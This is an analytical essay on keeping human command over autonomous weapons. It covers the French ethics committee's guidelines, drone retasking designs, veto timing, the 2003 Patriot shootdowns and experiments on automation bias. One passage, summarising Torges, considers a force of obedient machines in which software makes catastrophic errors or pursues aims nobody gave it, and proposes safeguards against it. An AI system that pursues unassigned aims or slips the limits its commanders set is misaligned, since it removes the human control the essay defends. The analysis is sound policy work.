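The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) reports that in April 2018 state delegations wanted weapons to respect a "double principle of command and subordination". Subordination here means that people frame, redefine and adjust a weapon's mission and make the concrete decisions about when and where to use lethal force. Delegations also said that a system must not become able to repurpose itself automatically and repeatedly.

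The summary adds that the chain of command must keep a communication link with the weapon, through a variety of means, even if the link is intermittent. An intermittent link limits a commander's control. If the brigade's drone flies at 20 metres a second and regains contact briefly once a minute, it covers 1.2 kilometres between contacts. Such brief contact is enough for someone to cancel the mission or name a new target, but hardly enough to supervise an attack.

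A strict reading of the passage rules out a drone that searches without a link. The brigade could try to comply by using a relay drone or a satellite channel, and using the weapon only where one of them works. But the document is a non-binding summary of what delegations said, and the proposals for commanding without a link, discussed below, reject this part of it.

### Where the French committee drew the line

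The French committee's 2021 opinion centers on whether a weapon can leave the mission its commander set. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can change its own rules of operation, particularly for engaging targets, and go beyond a fixed framework of use without the command assessing the situation. A partially autonomous weapon, which the committee credits with the five benefits, stays within limits that the commander sets after assessing the situation. It must also have safeguards that prevent the command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and to report.

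The distinction is less clear than it looks. Software that changes its own rules does so because of another rule that a person wrote, and the committee noted that some experts consider a machine modifying its own programming a contradiction in terms. It also conceded that overriding the specifications might occasionally bring an advantage that a commander would accept. It therefore based the distinction on technical and organisational safeguards as well as proper use. Two drones with identical recognition software might be classified differently if one has a locked search area and the other has an area that any operator can delete from a menu.

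France arguably gave up very little by renouncing fully autonomous systems, since French military definitions describe them as systems that "do not yet exist". Two members of the French parliament used a broader definition in 2020, close to the ICRC's, which would probably include the brigade's searching drone.

The committee gave four reasons for renouncing weapons that can change their own rules, and for refusing to make or export them:

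- They would break the chain of command.
- They would conflict with the constitutional principle that France's political leaders are free to dispose of the armed forces, since nobody fully disposes of a weapon that can reset its own mission.
- They would offer no assurance of compliance with the law of war. The committee's example is a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and childlike features, a dilemma that soldiers themselves do not resolve the same way every time.
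- They would contradict French soldiers' commitments to honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity, and could damage cohesion in the ranks.

The arguments from the chain of command and the constitution follow almost directly from the definition, so better engineering cannot weaken them. The argument from the law of war concerns performance and could weaken if machines came to judge hard cases as well as soldiers do. The committee also applied this argument more narrowly than it could have, since a partially autonomous weapon that never leaves its assigned area can misjudge the same armed teenager.

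The committee demanded five guarantees before France designs or fields a partially autonomous weapon. The command guarantee is a continuous chain of responsibility with internal control. Risk control covers risk analysis, technical and operational validation, and systematic feedback from use. Compliance means legal checks throughout the weapon's life, and competence means training for soldiers and awareness among the authorities. Confidence comes from formally qualifying the critical automated functions and keeping control of the hardware and software. The brigade can train its pilots and send back honest reports, but it has to trust that the software has been properly qualified.

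### Three designs under guidelines 5 to 8

Four of the committee's guidelines turn the command guarantee into rules that a staff can check a design against. Guideline 5 requires the command to evaluate the consequences of every lethal action, and lets only the chain of command change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it. Guideline 6 requires a framework for each mission that states the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon must be unable to depart from that framework unless the chain of command intervenes. Under guideline 7, someone must alert the chain of command in an urgent situation, and the chain of command must explicitly validate any new framework. Under guideline 8, one weapon should not be able to give another a mission that departs from the initial framework without prior validation.

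The word "capacity" makes guideline 6 strict. A drone that could fly out of its area, but has instructions not to, would fail.

Suppose the manufacturer offers the brigade three versions of its drone. In the version with a fixed target list, the staff loads pictures and last known positions of three particular vehicles, an area of two square kilometres and a time limit of ten minutes. The drone attacks one of the three or, when the time runs out, lands and disarms. It cannot add a fourth vehicle to the list itself, so it satisfies guideline 6, and guidelines 7 and 8 do not apply. Guideline 5 is harder to satisfy, because nobody can cancel the mission after the link fails. But under that guideline the command must keep the power to cancel, not necessarily be able to use it at every moment, and a time limit is in effect a cancellation given in advance. The brigade could deploy this version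 with the ten-minute limit but not with a six-hour limit, because in six hours one of the vehicles may be a wreck with medics around it.

The version with target updates in flight is acceptable when a person in the chain of command sends the new target and the drone can verify who sent it. The manufacturer might find it more convenient for the drone to find a better target itself, send a picture and switch after ten seconds if nobody objects. This breaks guidelines 5 and 7, because under jamming nobody can object and every switch would go through. The same hardware is acceptable if the drone keeps its old target until a person approves the new one.

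Updates also risk changing a weapon's field of employment. The committee let commanders modify a mission freely, but required a regulated technical and operational process for any change in the field of employment. If testers have tried a drone only against tanks, a message telling it to attack boats would be such a change, however senior the officer who sent it.

In the version where drones retask each other, a drone with a low battery hands its vehicle to a neighbour. If one order covers both drones and that vehicle, the handover stays within the framework. Guideline 8 does not cover drones with different limits, for example if one has the north bank of a river and the other the south. The safest reading is that the receiving drone must check each request against its own limits, in its own software, so that a fault or a hacker in the first drone cannot release the second from those limits.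 It must also check against the original order, not the latest handover, because small extensions add up. If each handover could enlarge the area by 10 per cent, ten of them would make it 2.6 times as large.

| Design | The brigade can deploy it if | It cannot if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target list | The list expires while the staff's picture of the area is still good | Software can add targets, or the list outlives that picture |
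| Target update in flight | A person orders the change and the drone can verify the sender | Silence counts as approval |
| One drone retasking another | The receiving drone checks each request against its own original limits | The sending drone can widen those limits |

Under these rules, the brigade's searching drone resembles a fixed list with a single entry, "armoured vehicles". It could pass if its area and time of operation are tightly limited. Guidelines 5 to 8 do not cover whether its software can recognise an armoured vehicle, which is for testers to determine.

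### The right to disagree with the software

The French Ministry of Defence's 2025 *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* covers software that only advises people, which the 2021 opinion left out. The committee wrote that decisions about using such software must stay subordinate to the command's own assessment of the situation. Lower levels of command may decide where they are best placed to judge, but must report their decisions upwards. The committee also wanted clear responsibilities for everyone involved, including manufacturers, programmers and the annotators who label training data.

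Its most practical provision is that commanders and operators must be able to depart from the software's result, drawing on their experience, their intuition or a talk with their staff. The armed forces must treat their doubts as legitimate, and a commander who has doubts should check the result whenever possible. This would be useful in a headquarters with planning tools like those in the American DASH experiments, where the tools' errors were subtle.

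Commanders may find it hard to use their right to overrule the software. Those who lose soldiers after overruling it will have to justify their decision, while those who lose soldiers after following it can cite its recommendation. An army that wants its officers to use the right would have to question both groups equally hard.

The committee was also more open to automation in 2025 than its 2021 guidelines might suggest. It wanted the command to be able to adjust a system's level of automation to circumstances, and said that it must be possible to automate certain tasks, for example in a saturation attack, when many weapons arrive at once. This fits the 2021 guidelines as long as a person makes the adjustment. A drone that switched itself from "ask first" to "attack" on detecting jamming would break guideline 6, unless the commander had specifically ordered that switch before launch.

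### Orders for a weapon out of contact

Several authors think that orders given before launch can largely replace a live link. Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that advanced AI could make war faster than human thought, which would make the commander's intent decisive. Australian doctrine defines intent as a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state, on which subordinates can act when they receive no further orders.

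Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons, modelled on the advance care directive that tells doctors what a patient wants done if the patient can no longer decide. People would write the directive with expert help and without time pressure. Simulations would show a cyber defence that acts faster than anyone can follow in slow motion, and would speed up an underwater vehicle's long, uneventful patrol, so that people could judge both at a human pace. Devitt offers a method but leaves others to set the legal and operational limits of each directive.

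The medical comparison is helpful but fails in two ways. Patients sign directives about their own bodies, while a commander's directive also covers civilians who never agreed to it. And an enemy, unlike an illness, will study the directive to find a case it left out.

Miller's model has more bearing on design. It defines human control over a weapon as whatever control a commander needs to command responsibly, which leads to three requirements. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and can't do and tell their troops, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate the causes when it behaves unexpectedly. In Miller's example, a tank-hunting weapon raises false alarms slightly more often than a person would, so the commander keeps it on stretches of road far from towns, plans roadblocks to hold civilians back, and reserves the human-piloted helicopters for the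 fighting in the towns.

Miller wants the commander to decide beforehand what the weapon will do if jamming cuts off contact. It may carry on if the mission would be lawful without supervision, but it must stop attacking if the mission is lawful only because someone is supervising it. If a weapon cannot store such an instruction, commanders should plan as though nobody were supervising it. Before each launch, the brigade staff can ask whether they would send the drone if they knew the link would fail.

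Hepworth and colleagues go further and would replace "meaningful human control", a phrase long popular in the Geneva debate, with "meaningful human command". Under this approach, a commander states intent and limits, and the machine works out how to achieve that intent within them. In their fictional example, an unarmed ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The message does not reach the commander, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander learns of this partway and approves.

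The authors see this as disciplined initiative, the quality armies value in a good corporal. The French guidelines would not cover an unarmed vehicle, but the same conduct in a weapon would breach guidelines 6 and 7. On a 40-minute drive, few commanders would complain about the difference between 5 and 7 per cent, which is 48 seconds. But an armed drone might have a limit on how close to a village it may strike, and nobody could accept software that traded that limit against mission success.

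The commander could have settled the matter by adding one line to the order: "if you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10 per cent." The vehicle would then have carried out an instruction given in advance, and nobody would have had to ask whether it understood what the commander wanted.

The main objection to the approach is that machines may not understand intent. Hepworth and colleagues report a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army in which Robert Bunker judged that machines could accept risk but not take part in mutual trust. He answered "yes and no" on shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative, partly because of the fog of war and partly because of doubts about moral situations. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to yes, adding that a machine's understanding is only functional and its initiative bounded. They cite recent advances in AI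 but rely mainly on their story about the ground vehicle. They wrote the vehicle's good judgement into the story themselves, so it is not evidence that real vehicles have any.

Software can now turn a spoken order into a route and a set of limits. The remaining difficulty is what the order leaves out. A lieutenant told to hold a bridge knows not to shell the refugees crossing it, because the lieutenant and the commander have had the same training and live under the same law. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, treats as an open question whether autonomous command systems could apply ethical principles consistently under stress, uncertainty and deliberate interference, and how anyone would verify that they did.

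*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) proposes shifting attention from how reliable a model is to how well people and machines think together as a situation changes. That is sensible advice for a headquarters, where people are present to think with the machine, but it is of little help with a drone that has lost its link to its operator.

A workable compromise for weapons is to let the software use the commander's intent as a reason to do less than the order allows, but never more. In 2018 delegations discussed a similar design, an underwater vessel that would compare sonar signals with a register of ships and withhold or divert its torpedoes if the target proved to be civilian. A drone that wrongly holds its fire usually wastes a sortie, but the same error is much worse for a gun that protects a camp from rockets, so commanders would have to give that gun broader orders.

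### Losing the soldier who says no

These rules are meant to produce weapons that do what the chain of command wants. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes the danger of an entire force that always obeys. Human armies combine obedience with a small margin of independence. A unit can question an order that doesn't match what it sees, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. So not every unit will automatically carry out a bad order from the top.

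Automation removes human subordinates one layer at a time. A pilot who directs several "loyal wingman" drones has no human wingmen who might hesitate. The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divides the work among a swarm. If armies keep adding such layers, one person, or one hacked computer, could end up controlling a decisive share of the force. Torges names three ways this could go wrong: an outside attacker could break in, an insider could stage a coup, or the software itself could make a catastrophic error or pursue aims nobody gave it.

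Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 50 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰). If automation reduces the number of people needed to three, that chance rises to about 86 per cent.

Real refusals are rarer and less independent than this, and one refusal may not stop anything. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of fleeing civilians, but many people were already dead. The independence of these men saved some lives, and a force of perfectly obedient machines would not have had it.

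Torges borrows three safeguards from nuclear weapons, where a handful of people also control overwhelming force. Integrity of command means that weapons act only on genuine orders, which requires cryptographic authentication and hardened systems. Containment limits how much of the force can be reached from any one point and avoids weaknesses shared by all its parts. Soundness of command checks the orders themselves, by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by building in refusals on narrow grounds such as legality. Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which constrains them.

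A brigade can easily limit how many drones an intruder can seize by dividing them among separate consoles. If it runs 60 drones from one console, an intruder who takes over that console gets all 60, whereas splitting them evenly among six consoles would expose only ten at a time. This does not protect against a flaw in the software that all six consoles run.

Soundness is harder, and the French guidelines do not provide it. They give the chain of command every power over the weapon and do not specify what the weapon should do if the chain gives an unlawful order, although French law forbids a soldier to carry one out. A list of protected places that the drone will not strike, whoever gives the order, could fill part of the gap. It would work as a refusal only if the brigade commander could not edit it alone, so perhaps a legal officer at division should also have to approve changes. The list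 would stop an order to bomb a listed hospital, but not one to fire on an unarmed crowd at a crossroads.

### Command cultures

Armies differ in how much independence they allow their soldiers. Mission command, in which a commander says what to achieve and leaves subordinates to decide how, grew out of Prussian practice about 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it, as have the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand forces, but not all of them define it the same way. In the comparison by Hepworth and colleagues, only New Zealand omits mutual trust from its principles, and only Australia, Canada and the United States include initiative. Only Australia includes verification, which is probably the principle a commander of machines needs most.

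The Chinese People's Liberation Army serves the Communist Party. Its units generally pair a commander with a political commissar, and Party committees take the major decisions. For years the Chinese military press has complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand a superior's intention, make a decision, deploy troops or cope with surprises. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Party's general secretary, can authorise a nuclear launch. The Russian army inherited the Soviet habit of having higher headquarters plan in detail and battalions carry out rehearsed drills. Its doctrine also values initiative, but mainly in finding a way to fulfil the plan.

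AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to hand consequential decisions to anyone or anything else. This is persuasive for nuclear launch, but distrust of subordinates could have the opposite effect with cheap drones. Leaders who worry that soldiers will desert or argue could prefer software that executes a centrally written order. An army used to central control might find guideline 6 easy to satisfy and be slow to require a second authorization.

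A Western army is more likely to go wrong by treating a drone as another subordinate it can delegate to. A British or Australian brigade gives a good lieutenant plenty of latitude, but it has watched that lieutenant train for years, can ask for an explanation afterwards, and can convene a court martial if the explanation is bad.

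## Dividing the work between operator and machine

A brigade cannot give a drone the latitude it gives a good lieutenant, so the staff has to assign each function in an attack to a person or a machine. A label such as "supervised" is too vague for this. An attack involves at least six functions: finding objects, identifying them, deciding whether to attack, carrying out the attack, stopping it if something changes, and assessing the result. The staff then checks that each person has the time, information and means to do their part.

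For the brigade's drone with terminal guidance, the list might look like this.

| Function | Who does it | What the staff checks |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot, with software that draws boxes around vehicles | Whether the pilot still looks at what lies outside the boxes |
| Identify | Pilot | Whether the video is sharp enough, at lock-on distance, to tell a troop carrier from a bus |
| Decide | Pilot, under the company commander's orders | Whether the pilot knows what stands near the target, and can ask |
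| Attack | Drone | Whether the tracker stays on the marked vehicle |
| Stop | Pilot while the link holds, then nobody | How long the drone flies after the link fails |
| Assess | Pilot of a second drone | Whether a second drone is available, and its pilot knows what the first one aimed at |

The pilot's control is weakest in the "Stop" row. Suppose the pilot locks on from 1,000 metres and a jammer cuts the link at 300 metres. At 20 metres a second, the pilot can call off the attack during the first 35 seconds but not the last 15. In those 15 seconds, a bus at 50 kilometres an hour could travel about 200 metres towards the target. The staff might accept that risk on an empty track but not in a village.

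When a check fails, the staff can give the function to someone else or change the conditions until the check succeeds. If it does neither, it should not use the drone, even though it may be tempted to leave the function assigned to the pilot despite the failed check.

If a drone searches for its own target, the software identifies the vehicle and the commander has to make the decision already at launch. The commander then needs to know what is in the whole search area, about 80 hectares in the earlier estimate, not just what is around one vehicle.

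Adding automation does not always improve the division of work. In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for defence policymakers, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez find that many tasks don't need high autonomy and that the best solutions combine machine and human control. The difficulty is finding a combination in which the human has real control.

### A veto that comes two seconds late

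In an illustrative case, a radar detects a rocket 10 seconds before the latest moment an interceptor could launch and still reach it. The system needs 4 seconds to track the rocket, classify it and calculate an interception. The operator then needs 8 seconds to recognise an error, for instance that the "rocket" is a friendly drone returning to base. Together they need 12 seconds, so the interceptor has already launched by the time the operator can recognise the error and press the veto button.

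Requiring approval for each shot doesn't solve this, because the rocket lands before a careful operator finishes checking. An operator who has seen that happen once will approve within 6 seconds, before completing the check, yet the log will record a human decision for every shot.

The staff has better options. It could place a radar further forward to gain the missing time. It could show the operator the raw track from the moment of detection, so that the two jobs happen at the same time and the 8 seconds fit into the 10, provided the early track is clear enough to judge. Or it could do the checking in advance by keeping friendly aircraft out of that airspace for the next hour.

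Even a 12-second warning would be too short if 8 seconds is only the operator's average time to recognise an error, because roughly half the errors would take longer. A designer should start from the time that nearly all operators need on a bad night. If that is 14 seconds, the system needs to give 18 seconds of warning to count as supervised.

### How many machines one person can run

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one operator can handle with a simple formula:

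machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. If each drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can attend to four others during those 60 seconds and so manage five in all.

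Five drones is the maximum, because at 15 seconds each they fill the whole 75-second cycle and leave the operator no spare time. The formula also omits the time the operator needs to remember what a particular drone was doing. If that takes 5 seconds, interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the maximum falls to four. If one drone finds a possible target and the operator needs 45 seconds to examine it, 60 ÷ 45 + 1 gives 2.3, so the operator can then manage only two drones.

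The formula also assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. If each of the five needs attention a fifth of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴). Jamming is worse because it affects all five at once, and the last drone in the queue then waits a minute.

The formula also leaves out the consequences of a mistake. Five reconnaissance drones that drift off course waste some battery, but five armed ones may kill someone. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned before a US congressional commission whether one person supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it does harm, Military Times reported. For attack functions, a staff would do better to let one pilot fly five drones to the area but examine only one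 target at a time, with the other four drones unable to attack.

### Why rocket defence gets by with a supervisor

For decades, warships and bases have used guns and interceptors that can fire by themselves while a person supervises and can veto a shot. Nobody approves each shot because rockets can arrive within seconds, perhaps dozens at a time, and waiting for approval would leave the camp undefended. Adding operators doesn't help, since each of them still needs the 8 seconds.

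The need for speed alone would not make this acceptable, because a drone hunting vehicles in a town might also need to be fast. Rocket defence has other advantages. Incoming rockets carry nobody, and mistaking a bird or balloon for one wastes only an interceptor. The defended place is fixed, so the crew can learn what normally flies there. The sensor also views a simpler scene. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but accepts that they may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter.

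Operators do most of their work before a rocket appears. They choose when to turn on automatic fire, which sectors it covers and which kinds of track it may engage, and they turn it off when a friendly helicopter is due. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three ways to control such a weapon: limits on the weapon itself, limits on where it operates, and interaction with a person during use. Rocket defence relies mainly on the first two. The third covers a supervisor noticing over several minutes that the system is behaving oddly, which a person has time to do.

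These conditions do not always hold. Interceptors and debris may fall on populated areas, and if friendly aircraft are flying in the same airspace as the missiles, a target may be an aircraft with people aboard.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots at aircraft and missiles. Its software sorts radar tracks into classes, largely by how they move. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew could not see the aircraft, and their screen showed a missile coming at their radar. They queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, a transponder that answers a coded signal, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide,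 they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

In findings published in 2004, the British defence ministry's board of inquiry said the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider air picture. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

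On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile, and US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Americans had mistaken the aircraft for one. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters ordered the launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired without a separate order.

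In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the operators had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more involvement and control. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If, for illustration, the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would be friendly aircraft. A test report could correctly give this system an accuracy of 99.99 per cent, but a crew relying on that figure would trust the warnings far too much.

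In the Tornado case, the operators had enough time (a minute) and a working control, but almost all their information came from the machine they were supposed to be checking. In the F/A-18 case, if Scharre is right, even "decide", one of the six functions, had passed to the machine without the people involved realising it.

People still disagree about whom to blame. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the two accidents to a software error that set off a cascade of human and machine failures, which a habit of defaulting to automatic settings made worse. According to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018), Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation, cited a Patriot shootdown that killed a pilot as an example of poor human judgement when he spoke to state delegations in Geneva. An operator did accept a false classification,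 which supports Lewis's view, but a different operator with the same screen, training and time to decide would quite likely have done the same, so replacing the operator would have fixed little.

Crews have also erred by disbelieving the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly judged otherwise.

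### What experiments find about trust

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on these errors in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In each of ten rounds, participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They had 10 seconds for the easier pictures and 7 for the harder ones. In most rounds, a "team member" presented as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers had made the opinion right or wrong at random.

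Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence. In their account, people with a little knowledge trust AI too readily, and people who learn more come to see its limits. The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

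In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey of ordinary citizens. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. A commander would care more about the trials in which the advice was wrong, where the adjusted estimates are 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

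Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference between cadets and civilians to military education and AI training, though they do not claim to have proved it. The civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice pictures right against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the adjusted estimates allow for that. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent), which suggests that operators can use a system's test record when they know it.

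Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and take this as a sign that training did not cure aversion to AI. That figure looks too high. They describe counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their count of 516 is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice). The count therefore seems to include the many trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, much of the reported aversion is cadets agreeing with the AI.

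Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a targeting system in real use. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm rather than the automation bias that many people fear, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion. A reader of that blog objected that people may behave more carefully when researchers are watching, a fair objection that applies to every experiment here. The experiments also lacked pressures of real operations, such as a superior waiting for the next target or the loss of a friend that morning.

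*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian study, found that labels of the kind image recognition produces had no significant effect on trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. Each trainee controlled a simulated remote gun that protected a patrol and watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching. Some clips carried correct labels, some carried wrong labels and some had none. After finding no significant effect among 54 trainees who saw clear footage, the researchers blurred the footage for another 27 and again found none. With samples this small, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

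Whether the stranger held a rifle or an oddly shaped camera mattered far more. The estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94 per cent with the rifle to 32 per cent with the camera in the clear footage, and from 87 to 20 per cent in the blurred footage. The correct response to a camera was to hold fire, so roughly two in three participants would have shot someone holding one in the clear footage. This does not fit the suggestion by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that participants tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger. Correct labels did not measurably help them.

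People do follow bad advice when they have almost no time and can't see well. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 volunteers, not described as soldiers, search for targets in a virtual drone flight with poor visibility. A marker turned red or blue to show the AI's assessment, and the volunteers had about two and a half seconds to answer. With correct cues they were right 87 to 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent, about chance, when a wrong cue appeared instantly, and to 61.1 per cent when it came after a delay. The fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and accuracy.

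Baker and colleagues also combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight. The teams were right only 74 per cent of the time when wrong cues appeared instantly, because their members had made the same mistakes, but 100 per cent of the time when the wrong cues were delayed. A commander who puts two operators on the same screen to check each other may therefore gain little from the second operator. Adding brain signals recorded before the volunteers answered raised the teams' accuracy with instant wrong cues from 74 to 82 per cent, but brigades are unlikely to equip pilots with electrodes soon.

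Time pressure probably explains much of the difference between these results. The Israeli and West Point participants had time to reason about their judgements, while the drone volunteers had to react quickly. If that is right, automation bias is worst when operators have the least time to veto the machine, which is also when armed forces most want automation.

Surveys of trust are less useful here, since people can say they trust a system and still ignore it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports how senior officers at two US war colleges rated hypothetical AI systems in October 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust rose from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise. They also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when a person kept some control. Those preferences are reasonable, but officers may not act on them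 when they are tired.

### Screens, training and the dog handler

Puscas points out that an interface lets the operator control a system in at least two ways, by watching what it does and by stopping or overriding it, but only if the interface is usable and the operator has trained on it. The experiments and the Patriot cases suggest more specific rules for the brigade's consoles.

The screen should show the operator the tactical picture before it shows the software's classification. A second or two may be enough for the operator to form a view to weigh against the classification. Where there is no time for that, the classification is effectively the decision, and the staff should treat it as one. The screen should also make the current mode obvious, so that nobody has to remember whether "ready" means "ready to fire" or "firing now". It should keep information from an independent source,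 such as a flight schedule or a second sensor, separate from the classification, because a symbol that merges the two looks like stronger evidence than it is.

In the Israeli experiments, showing people the basis for a recommendation made them more willing to consider it, which is good if the recommendation is sound. But a neat list of reasons can also persuade operators to accept a bad target. Designers can test for this by attaching equally neat explanations to wrong recommendations and counting how many operators still object. Puscas considers dashboards that reveal part of the AI's reasoning worthwhile, but warns that they make the interaction more complex, which can itself weaken control.

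Training should include plenty of false alarms, which the Patriot crews had lacked. Crews also need practice in talking to each other. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes an experiment in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often, and talked less before deciding, than crews with a paper checklist. A drill in which one person must argue against the software's classification would restore some of that conversation, if there is time for it. Operators learn when a system tends to fail, but a software update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong, and the brigade should then treat them as partly untrained.

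*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) suggests that people who work with autonomous or opaque systems in war and medicine should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs, rather than as users. Handlers don't need to know how a dog's brain works, but they do need to know how their particular dog behaves, what distracts it and when to keep it on the lead. A handler also clearly answers for what the dog does, which Wood sees as a way to keep responsibility traceable.

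Wood also separates kinds of trust that people often merge. A system can hit vehicles reliably and still take no account of civilians standing beside them. A system with a safeguard that makes it hold fire will hit less often, but an army may have good reason to trust it more. A seller's reliability figure covers only how consistently the system hits its targets.

The comparison with dogs is useful for training, because it implies months with a particular system, regular re-testing and the right to refuse to take it out. It fits less well in operations, where a handler usually has one dog within earshot, while the brigade hopes that one pilot will run five drones that may be out of contact. A software fault also affects every drone running the same software, unlike one dog's bad habit. Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect and treats it as a starting point, with the aim that people will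 eventually see such systems as collaborators. That aim is hard to reconcile with a commander's duty to keep people in charge, and operators can follow the dog handler's example without adopting it.

### What an approval button proves

At the September 2026 hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In her view, the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a compressed targeting process makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado are a good example of Mysyshyn's point, since they pressed the button themselves.

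Some writers even doubt that last-moment approval is the right role for a person. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that late human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and the decision is often irreversible. Lewis had similarly suggested in Geneva that broad human involvement may protect civilians better than a human decision at the end. One of his examples was a drone strike without autonomous targeting, in which special forces mistook a vehicle full of civilians for an ambush.

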